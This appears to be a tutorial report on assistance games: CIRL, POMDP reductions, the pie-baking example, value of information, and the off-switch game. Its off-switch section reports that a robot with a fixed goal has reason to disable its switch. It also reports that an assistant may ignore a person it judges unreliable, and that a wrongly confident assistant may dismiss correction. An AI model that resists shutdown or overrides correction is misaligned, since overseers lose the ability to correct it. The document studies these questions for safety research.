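# Ask first, prepare first, or guess and be corrected: what an assistant should do when it does not know the goal

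## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistant often has to start work before it knows what the person wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a small case in a simulated kitchen. A user wants to cook one of eight dishes. Six ingredients are on two shelves behind doors, and only one door can be open at a time. The user can take out the ingredients in any order but has to mix them before heating them. A computer helper observes every move and can open doors, fetch ingredients, mix and bake. It cannot see which recipe the user is following, so any step it takes toward the wrong dish is wasted.

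A helper in this position can follow one of three strategies. It can ask first, before doing any work on the task. The answer removes the doubt, but asking interrupts the person, and no work gets done until they reply.

The assistant can prepare first by taking the robust steps and leaving the goal-dependent choice until it knows more. A step is robust if it belongs to a best plan under every candidate goal the assistant takes seriously. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give two everyday examples in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. A restaurant prepares for a range of likely orders before any customer sits down, and an Uber driver without a passenger waits close to many probable pickup points.

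The assistant can also guess and correct, acting on the most promising candidate goal and repairing the result if the person objects. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. In one episode, it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks. The same assistant also digs out the foundation once the player has marked the outline, which takes very little knowledge of the finished house. One assistant can therefore use different strategies at different points in a job.

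*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) names almost the same options as this report: ask the user, help with the most likely goals, or help with a large number of possible goals. Fern and Tadepalli thought direct questions were often difficult because people and computers lacked a common language. That obstacle has largely gone now that assistants converse in ordinary sentences, but answering a question still takes the person's time. Whether a question is worth that time depends on what the assistant could have done without the answer. Working this out requires a model that puts questions, preparations and mistakes on one scale.

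### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the idea, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a game between two players with the same goal but different information, in which the system has to learn the goal by interacting with the person.

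*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues still use nearly unchanged. The definition's parts are easiest to understand alongside the kitchen example.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world, which both parties can see | where each ingredient is, what is mixed or hot, which door is open |
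| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | the actions of the person (H, for human) and of the assistant (R, for robot) | the user can do everything; the helper cannot pour or put things back |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions | fetching an ingredient takes it off the shelf |
| Θ | the set of candidate goals; a single one is θ | the eight recipes |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the shared reward, which depends on θ | −1 for every step except pouring, so a shorter route scores higher |
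| P₀(s, θ) | the prior: probabilities of starting states and goals before any evidence | equal odds on the recipes |
| γ | the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 | 1, since a late step costs as much as an early one |

Play begins when chance picks a starting state and a goal from the prior. The person sees θ. The assistant does not, although both know the prior. In the 2016 version the two then act at the same moment, step after step; in the kitchen they take turns. Either way each sees what the other did, and both collect the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected discounted total,

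E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor puts a price on delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps late counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

A candidate goal can be more complex than the name of a dish. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program must pass. In their Minecraft game, θ is a complete grid of blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible grids.

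The robot shares the person's reward in the sense that it always aims for high reward for the person, while learning what that takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Economists have long studied employers whose employees have desires of their own, and much of the difficulty there comes from conflicting interests. An assistance game has no such conflict, so whatever goes wrong in it is due to a lack of information or computing power. Because the reward is shared, anything that bothers the person also lowers the assistant's reward. The nuisance of a question and the effort of undoing a bad guess therefore both count as negative amounts in R.

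### How the assistant's belief changes

The assistant's belief is its set of probabilities over the candidate goals, which it updates as evidence arrives. Before the first move the belief equals the prior. After that the evidence comes mostly from what the person does, and Bayes' rule gives the update. For each goal, multiply the old probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted as this person just did. Then divide every product by their sum, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

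new P(θ) = P(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / Z.

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in state s, and Z is the sum of the products.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a helper considers three dishes possible and that the person reaches for the flour.

| Dish | Old belief | Chance of reaching for flour | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.857 |
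| Omelette | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.086 |
| Custard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.057 |

The products add up to 0.35, so after one reach the probability of the cake rises from 0.5 to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.857. If the person had reached for the eggs instead, and that had been equally likely for all three dishes, the probabilities would not have changed, because an action that is equally likely under every goal gives the assistant no evidence about which goal the person has.

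The inference depends entirely on the third column, so the assistant needs a way to fill it in. Fern and colleagues assume that people are "close to rational", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for the goal. They then adjust this assumption to the particular user's habits. How much rationality to assume is a choice that affects what the assistant learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied it in a simulated navigation task in which a person guides a robot across a grid and the robot infers which places are valuable. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, too many different goals led to the same predicted path.

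The update therefore depends on what the assistant assumes about the person's entire policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions under every goal, and not only on the action it observes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If omelette-makers in this household flour their pans, the table above is wrong, and the assistant will become confident in the wrong dish.

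### From a game to a decision problem

Games with two decision-makers are hard to analyse because each one's best move depends on what the other does. Fixing a model of the person's behaviour removes this difficulty and leaves a decision problem for the assistant alone, of a kind that researchers have studied for decades.

The simplest such problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the decision-maker repeatedly sees the full state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so the decision-maker has to act on a belief about the hidden part, based on observations that hint at it.

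To turn an assistance game into a POMDP, start by writing down the person's policy π(aᴴ | s, θ). Next, count the goal as part of the state, so that the full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees s and never θ. The person's moves then become part of how the world behaves. If the assistant takes action aᴿ, the probability that the visible state becomes s′ is

Σ π(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

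added up over everything the person might do. Finally, treat the person's action as the assistant's observation. Its probability depends on θ, and this is why it carries news about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and co-authors with the proof that the best reply to a fixed human policy in the game and the best policy in this POMDP are the same thing.

Fern and colleagues picture the result as a set of ordinary MDPs that look identical from inside. In this case there are eight, one for each recipe. The assistant is placed in one without being told which, and it stays there until the dish is done. If it knew the recipe, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Since it does not, it has to choose actions that do well on average over the eight, weighted by how likely it believes each one to be, while taking into account that some actions will help it learn which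 recipe it is.

In the POMDP, a question is one more action. It carries a penalty, leaves the ingredients where they are, and gives the assistant an unusually informative observation. Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments but expected the framework to handle them with only a little more lookahead. Asking first, preparing first, and guessing and correcting are therefore three policies for the same POMDP, and we can compare their expected total rewards. Finding the best possible policy is harder, because POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly.

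The POMDP view is older than the name "assistance game". In a 2007 conference paper, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. The 2014 article developed it into a "hidden-goal MDP". Both treat the person as part of the environment, following their habits whether or not anyone is helping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who may go out of their way to teach the assistant. They showed that this game still reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players, and that the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about the goal. They also acknowledged that nobody can program the human half of such a team. The fixed model of the person is usually more practical for judging what an assistant should do,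 as long as one remembers that real people adapt. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, continues work on the two-player version and gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

### Learning the goal first and acting afterwards

The main alternative to an assistance game is two-phase reward learning, in which the system first learns the reward function and then acts on the result without asking further questions. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah described this as a system with two separate modules. One interacts with the person and produces an estimate of the reward function, which may be a probability distribution. The other maximises expected reward using that estimate. In an assistance game, a single process does both jobs, and it learns about θ only to the extent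 that learning helps it act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the effect of the division with an example. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the first phase, the person makes two items while the robot watches. In the second, the robot works alone and makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It can no longer learn anything about θ, so it does best by acting as if θ were the average of the values it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

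A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. If they simply make what they like best, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, settles on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each item, their own output would have been worth 1 instead of 1.02, but the robot would have taken θ to be 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. A sensible person therefore chooses what to make in order to show the robot their preferences, and has a strong reason to do so because the first phase is the only chance to communicate them. A robot that assumes the person is simply making what they like best then has a false model of their behaviour.

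Two-phase learning is a special case of the assistance game. Shah explained that the two are equivalent if all the communication must come before all the work. So an ideal assistant without that restriction can never do worse, since it could always choose to learn first and act later. This guarantee applies to ideal assistants with a correct model of the person, and Shah said explicitly that the argument sets aside how to build one.

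Shah holds that a system trained on human feedback need not suffer from the two-phase restriction, because feedback can also train an assistant that goes on learning while it works. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging because it rewards single, highly rated replies. On Shah's view, this problem comes from scoring one reply at a time, and ratings of whole conversations might well reward a good question.

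The two-phase arrangement cannot express a plan with a question in the middle. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is still at the office. It can make the crust now, ask about the filling when she comes home, and finish the pie according to her answer.

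## The pie example: cooking and asking in one plan

The pie example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire, Neel Alex and colleagues. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot does not know which. A guess would have a good chance of being wrong. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can start on that and ask her about the filling when she gets home.

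Shah said on TalkRL that the paper used an existing model of assistance and was meant to explain why he and his co-authors preferred it to the alternatives.

### A plan with a question inside it

Making the crust is a robust step. Waiting produces nothing, and it makes sense only because the robot expects Alice to come home and answer. Filling the pie is the only step that depends on θ, so the robot leaves it until last.

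The robot can settle on its whole policy before it touches the flour, even though it cannot yet say what it will bake.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The crust is unfinished | Work on the crust |
| The crust is ready and Alice is out | Wait |
| The crust is ready, Alice is home and has not yet named a filling | Ask her |
| The crust is ready and Alice has named a filling | Add that filling and bake |

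The last row covers three different endings. The robot does not yet know which one it will follow, but it knows it will have the answer by the time it has to choose. Such a plan is normal in a POMDP, where a policy can include a question at any point and make all later actions depend on the reply.

### Why two-phase learning cannot express the plan

In two-phase reward learning, the learning module hands a belief b over the candidate goals to the control module, which then looks for the policy π that maximises

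Σ b(θ) × V(π; θ),

added up over the fillings, where V(π; θ) is the total reward that π earns if the goal is θ. Only the learning module can ask questions, so π contains nothing but cooking and waiting. The robot will therefore do the same things whichever filling Alice wants.

Suppose the robot starts while Alice is at the office. The learning module gets no information from her, so it passes the prior to the control module. If each pie is worth the same to someone who wants it, the control module does best by making the most probable one. It makes the crust, which every pie needs, and goes straight on to the filling. Waiting for Alice would only delay the pie, because the control module's model of the world contains no way for her to tell it anything. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for an assistant that learns the true goal at some later time. As that time approaches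 infinity, the assistant cannot do better than maximise the average of the possible reward functions.

The designer could instead keep the learning phase open until Alice gets home. The robot would then ask her and bake the right pie, but it would have stood idle all afternoon, because making the crust belongs to the second phase. A two-phase robot has to either guess which pie she wants and bake it before she arrives or wait for her answer before it starts, so it cannot make the crust in the afternoon and choose the filling once she answers.

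A more cautious control module would not help. Shah mentioned that it could optimise for the worst case or the fifth percentile instead of the average. A robot built that way might choose a different pie, but it would still choose before finding out what Alice wanted.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from demonstrations, is an even stricter form of the same arrangement. In the usual set-up, as Shah described it, a person first demonstrates the entire task, typically by operating the robot remotely, and the robot later performs it alone. Alice would have to bake a whole pie by controlling the robot's arms before it could bake one for her.

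A programmer could write "crust first, then ask" into the software by hand, but would then be doing the planning that the robot was supposed to do, and would have to do it again for another dish, such as soup.

### When the two approaches are equivalent

Shah and his co-authors put two restrictions on the equivalence between reward learning and assistance. The game must be "two-phase", with all the communication before the work, and "communicative". Turner and colleagues, who took their formal framework from Shah's paper, define a communicative game as one where the person's actions do not affect how the world changes. In such a game, Alice can tell the robot about pies but cannot pass it the flour.

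Under these restrictions, only the robot's belief changes during the first phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to remember only its belief and the current state, so b contains everything useful from the first phase. No evidence arrives during the second phase, so the best the robot can do is maximise the sum above. A learning module that passes b to a control module therefore loses nothing, and the two approaches match. Conversely, any reward-learning problem becomes an assistance game of this restricted kind if the robot's questions count as its first-phase actions and Alice's answers count as hers.

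The equivalence assumes that the learning module chooses questions based on how they affect the later reward. If the module asks questions only to estimate θ, it may waste Alice's time on preferences that will never matter.

The pie plan breaks only the two-phase restriction. Alice still only talks, but she can do so after the robot has started cooking. Dropping the restriction to talking as well would let her work in the kitchen, where the robot could learn by watching her.

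### Why taking turns does not repair it

Alternating between the two phases does not solve the problem, because the two modules are still separate and neither takes account of what the other will do. The robot might spend ten steps learning, ten acting, ten more learning, and so on. Shah said that people suggested this so often that he and his co-authors named it interactive reward learning and included it to show why it fails.

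In the pie example, such a robot may succeed by luck. Suppose the control module has the first turn, while Alice is out. Apple is the most probable filling, so the robot starts an apple pie by making the crust. If the turn ends just as the crust is ready and Alice walks in, the learning module asks which filling she wants before the robot has added one. If the turn lasts two steps longer, the robot has already baked an apple pie by the time it asks.

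The order of the work causes a second problem. Suppose the robot could peel the apples either before or after making the crust. For a control module planning for an apple pie, the two orders are equally good, since both produce the pie at the same time. An assistant that expected an answer from Alice would make the crust first, because peeled apples are no use in a cherry pie. The alternating robot has no reason to prefer that order, because it treats its current belief as final each time it acts.

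Shorter turns solve only part of the problem. If the robot could learn after every step, it would use Alice's answer sooner, but it would still not choose its earlier steps to prepare for an answer. It would also time its questions badly, because the learning module has no information about which step comes next and so cannot determine whether a question is urgent or can wait until the crust is done.

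To remove these faults, the designer would have to give the control module a forecast of what the robot will learn and when, and give the learning module a list of the decisions ahead. The two modules would then plan together, which is what Shah means by assistance. The software could still have several components, as long as the robot takes future learning into account when it decides what to do now.

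### Ideal assistants and real ones

All of this concerns ideal assistants. Shah and his co-authors wrote down a mathematical problem and asked whether people would want the behaviour that was optimal in it. They did not ask how to build a system that behaves that way. With three fillings, the robot's belief consists of three numbers, but with realistic goals the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

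Two-phase learning has the advantage of being easier to compute. Once the belief is fixed, the second phase is an ordinary MDP with an averaged reward function, and Turner and colleagues note that computers can solve MDPs efficiently. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, so nobody has a fast method that works for all of them. A designer might reasonably accept a worse plan if the robot can compute it.

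The gap has narrowed since 2020. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method, it learned to build little or nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. In their successful method, a neural network predicted rewards and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure used those predictions to choose actions. So separate components can work well, provided the planner has a forecast of what the person will do.

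Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since proved guarantees for a simpler game. In each round, the person, who alone knows the current preference, makes one move, and the assistant sees it and responds with one move. Their learning methods are efficient, and over many rounds they earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Each round ends after the assistant's response, so the assistant can't do anything like making the crust while it waits for an answer.

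Shah did not plan to work on such algorithms himself. He still thought that AI systems should plan their actions and their learning together, and he expected to keep arguing for this.

### The example in numbers

Comparing the three strategies in this example requires putting numbers on their drawbacks. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from the 2020 paper.

| Quantity | Value |
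|---|---|
| The robot's belief | apple 0.5, blueberry 0.3, cherry 0.2 |
| Making the crust | 3 steps |
| Filling and baking | 2 steps |
| The right pie | +10 |
| Each step until Alice has the right pie | −0.5 |
| A question | −1 |
| A wrong pie (K) | −4.5 |

With this belief, the robot's best guess is apple, which is wrong half the time. After a wrong pie, the robot starts again from the crust, which takes five extra steps. The correction cost K is 4.5: 2.5 for the extra steps (5 × 0.5), 1 for Alice's effort in correcting the robot, and 1 for the wasted ingredients. Alice names the filling she wanted when she corrects the robot, so the second pie is always right.

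A single formula covers every way the job can go:

total reward = 10 − 0.5n − q − 2w.

Here n is the number of steps until Alice has the right pie, q is the number of questions, and w is the number of wrong pies. Since n already includes the steps needed to replace a wrong pie, w accounts only for the correction and the ingredients.

The example assumes that each step carries a penalty of 0.5, whether the robot spends it baking or waiting. Alice answers truthfully and at once, so a question takes no steps, and its penalty of 1 represents the interruption. The discount factor is 1 because the penalty per step already accounts for delay. The robot's belief changes only when Alice answers or objects, so the example leaves out anything the robot might learn by watching her.

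The robot incurs a penalty for asking a question, so it has to weigh interrupting the person against making a mistake. Without the penalty, it could ask about everything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, instead lets an assistant wait for a person's approval without penalty. The paper notes that this is a simplifying assumption, and that earlier research found the main results about such assistants to depend on it.

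The example favors preparing first, because three of the five steps are the same for every pie. In many jobs, the work depends on the goal much earlier. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one set of tasks, AI agents recovered almost fully if they received missing information about the goal 10% of the way through, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%.

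The example has two cases, which differ in when Alice is home. In case A she is home throughout, so the robot can ask at any time. In case B she comes home after step 3, just when the crust can be ready. In both cases she is there when the first pie comes out of the oven after step 5, so she can object if it is the wrong one.

Case B adds a timetable to Shah's story. It also resembles the problem that Turner and colleagues studied, except that their assistant does not know when it will learn the goal and incurs no penalty for learning it. The timing in case B is convenient for the robot. Each further step that Alice stayed away would add a waiting penalty of 0.5 to any plan that depends on her answer.

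In Shah's story, the robot has to postpone its question because Alice is out, so the story cannot show whether postponing would be a good idea if she were home. Case A is needed to examine that situation. With Alice at home, even a two-phase robot can ask about the filling, make the crust and bake the right pie, so any reason to postpone the question has to come from the costs.

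## Asking first: what a question is worth

When Alice is at home, the robot can ask about the filling before it starts cooking. Whether it should ask depends on how much better it expects to do with her answer than without it. This difference is called the value of information. It equals the expected value of the best action after the answer minus the expected value of the best action now.

A simpler version of the pie example shows the calculation. Suppose the robot gets only one attempt, the right pie is worth 10, a wrong pie is worth nothing, and time does not matter. The robot still assigns probability 0.5 to apple, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.2 to cherry. Without asking, it does best to bake an apple pie, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If it asks Alice which filling she wants, it will bake the right pie, worth 10. The value of information is therefore 10 − 5 = 5.

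*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a question's value to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's work of 1966. The paper's program, REVOIR, estimates this value with a language model.

### Why a free question cannot hurt

If asking a question carries no penalty and changes only the assistant's belief, the question's value cannot be negative. The assistant can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, which gives the same expected reward as not asking. Choosing the best action for each answer gives at least that much.

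The same argument has a mathematical form. Under belief b, the best action is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × R(a; θ),

where R(a; θ) is the reward for action a if the goal is θ. The value of any single action is a linear function of the probabilities, so its graph is a straight line when there are only two candidate goals. Suppose Alice wants either apple, with probability p, or blueberry. An apple pie is worth 10p and a blueberry pie 10(1 − p). V follows whichever line is higher, so it falls from 10 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5 and climbs back to 10 at p = 1. The maximum of linear functions is always convex, which means that its graph never bends downwards.

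An answer o arrives with probability P(o) and changes the belief from b to b(o). The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals the old belief. For a convex function, the average of the values at several points is never less than the value at the average point. Therefore

Σ P(o) × V(b(o)) ≥ V(b).

The left side is the value of acting after the answer, and the right side is the value of acting now. They are equal only if the same action is best after every possible answer. So a question is worth something only if at least one answer would change what the assistant does.

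The proof assumes that the assistant finds the best action after each answer. A program that compares only a few candidate actions may miss the best one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the result holds for their own program if it compares enough candidates.

### The off-switch game

The simplest question an assistant can ask is whether to go ahead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

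A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not wait must choose using the average of U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is +6 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3.

| The robot's choice | Result if U = +6 | Result if U = −4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
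| Act at once | 6 | −4 | 3.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |

Waiting is worth 1.2 more than acting at once, because the person prevents a loss of 4 in 30% of cases. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, but it disappears only if the robot is certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. A robot that is unsure about U benefits from a working switch because the person's decision whether to use it gives the robot information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

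Waiting for the person's decision helps only because that decision depends on U. If lightning stopped the robot at random, so that it acted with a fixed probability p whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. That is never more than the robot could expect from the better of acting and switching itself off.

### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the person gives the wrong response with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 4.2(1 − e) − 1.2e, or 4.2 − 5.4e. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 3.66, which is still more than the 3.0 from acting at once. If e is above about 0.22, the robot does better by acting without waiting for permission.

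This threshold depends on how sure the robot is. If it were 95% confident that U was +6, acting at once would be worth 5.5, and waiting for the same person who errs 10% of the time would be worth only 5.11. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge whether it is driving well, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

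In their own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means a less reliable person. In the example with 70% confidence, β = 2 means that the person wrongly stops the good action about 5% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.86. With β = 5 it is worth 2.86, which is less than acting at once.

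If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot will defer to an imperfectly rational person only if it is uncertain.

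Even a perfectly rational person can give a poor answer if they lack information. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
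|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks for permission, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

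In this example the assistant can ask for permission but cannot describe the code. If it could describe the code, the person would allow only the two combinations that work, and the average would be 2. So asking "This code needs version 2.0. Shall I run it?" is more valuable than asking only "Shall I run it?"

The robot's belief can also be wrong, and since it uses that belief to calculate the value of asking, it may not notice that it needs to ask. A robot that is wrongly certain that U = +6 will calculate no benefit from waiting. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that designers should expect errors in the first version of an advanced system and want it to accept correction despite them. Adam Gleave gave an example in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). An assistant that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss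 a request for chocolate as reluctance to admit loving vanilla. The guarantee that a free question cannot hurt concerns expected value under the assistant's belief, so it is unreliable when that belief is wrong.

### Informative questions and useful questions

A rival way to choose questions is by information gain, the amount of uncertainty that the assistant expects the answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

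H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ),

in bits. Entropy is 0 if the assistant is certain and 1 if two goals are equally likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that assistants often pick questions this way until they reach a fixed number of questions or a set level of confidence. Their objection is that information gain takes no account of the reward that the assistant will earn afterwards.

In the one-attempt version of the pie example, "Do you want apple?" removes 1 bit of uncertainty and "Do you want blueberry?" removes 0.88, but either question raises the expected value of the pie from 5 to 8. The robot bakes blueberry after a "no" to apple, and apple after a "no" to blueberry, so either way it gets the pie wrong only if Alice wants cherry. Asking her which of 16 equally likely colours she would paint the house removes 4 bits, far more than any question about the filling, but doesn't raise the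 expected value of the pie.

On TalkRL, Shah described a new household robot trying to work out its owner's reward function. It starts sensibly by asking when they like to have dinner. Later it asks what colour they would paint the house, and eventually where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer gives some information about θ, so a module whose only task is to estimate θ has no reason to skip any of these questions.

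A person would not ask about the Martians, because they do not expect a landing. To make the same judgement, the robot has to predict which situations it will face and which choices it will have to make. In two-phase reward learning, the control module has that knowledge. An assistant that plans its actions and its learning together can use it to estimate how much the answer is worth. If the chance of a landing is one in a billion and the right hiding place is worth a million points, the answer is worth at most 0.001, far less than the penalty of 1 for a question in the pie example. As Shah pointed out, the robot can also ask later if a landing starts to look likely, so it has even less reason to ask now.

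A system with a separate learning phase can do better than Shah's robot if its designer specifies what the learning is for. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that chooses questions that help find a good policy, instead of trying to make the reward estimate equally accurate everywhere. The method still needs a description of the task, which Shah's robot lacked.

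Information gain is easier to calculate than the value of information, because the assistant does not have to work out the best action after every possible answer. It also favours questions that the person can answer confidently, since a hesitant reply removes little uncertainty. It may be a reasonable substitute when an assistant will have to help with many tasks that nobody can yet foresee, but the value of information is the better guide for a single pie.

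### What a question costs

To answer a question, the person usually has to stop what they are doing, read or listen to it, think about it and reply. Freedman and Gleave add that the robot has to wait while the person decides. An assistant should therefore ask only if the value of information is greater than the combined loss from the person's effort and the delay. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot follows a similar rule and asks only when the expected value of information is high enough. In the off-switch example with a reliable person, waiting gains 1.2, so the robot should ask if the loss from asking is 1 and act at once if it is 1.5.

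Even brief questions add up over a long job. Freedman and Gleave imagine a robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

An assistant can interrupt less often by asking for approval of an entire plan, but people find long plans harder to judge, so they are more likely to approve a bad one or reject a good one. Short, simple steps are easier to judge but require more questions. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant takes into account how hard a proposal will be to evaluate when it decides what to propose.

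The wording of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Alice can answer "Apple, blueberry or cherry?" with one word. If the robot asks "What kind of pie would you like?", she has to think of the possibilities herself, and she may name a pie that the robot cannot make.

### Asking first in the pie example

In case A of the full pie example, the robot asks Alice at once and finishes the pie after step 5. In case B, a robot that asks first does no work until she comes home after step 3, so the pie is ready after step 8.

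| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent waiting for Alice | 0 | 3 |
| Steps spent making the pie | 5 | 5 |
| The right pie | +10 | +10 |
| Penalty for all steps | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Penalty for the question | −1 | −1 |
| Total reward | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The robot's belief does not appear in the table. When the robot asks first, Alice always gets the right pie at the first attempt, so the total is the same whichever filling she wants and however sure the robot was beforehand. But if the robot had already been 99% sure of apple, the question would have been worth much less. The break-even points between the strategies therefore depend on how well the robot could do without asking.

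The difference of 1.5 between the two cases comes entirely from the three steps the robot spends idle in case B, when it could have been making the crust.

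## Preparing first: steps that serve every likely goal

To use those idle steps before it knows which pie Alice wants, the robot has to identify work that she will need for any of them.

### Finding the robust steps

The procedure is short:

1. Write a best plan for each candidate goal.
2. Mark the steps that appear in every plan.
3. Move those steps as early as the order of the work allows.
4. Carry them out, and stop at the first choice on which the plans differ.

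For the three pies, suppose that making the crust consists of mixing the dough, rolling it out and lining the tin.

| Step | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry | Can it come before the filling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the dough | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Roll it out | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Line the tin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Add the filling | apples | blueberries | cherries | (this is the choice) |
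| Bake | yes | yes | yes | no |

The plans share four of the five steps, but the robot can do only three of them in advance, because baking has to come after the filling.

A goal often has several best plans, and the robot can miss shared steps by comparing the wrong ones. If it picks the apple plan that starts with peeling instead of the equally fast one that starts with the dough, its three plans won't share a first step, and it will wrongly conclude that it has nothing to prepare. From the best plans for each goal, it should choose the ones that share the longest run of opening steps.

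The definition of a robust step also has a mathematical form. Let V*(s; θ) be the most reward that an assistant could earn from state s if it knew that the goal was θ, and let Q*(s, a; θ) be the most it could earn if it took action a first. Then a is robust in state s if

Q*(s, a; θ) = V*(s; θ) for every candidate goal θ.

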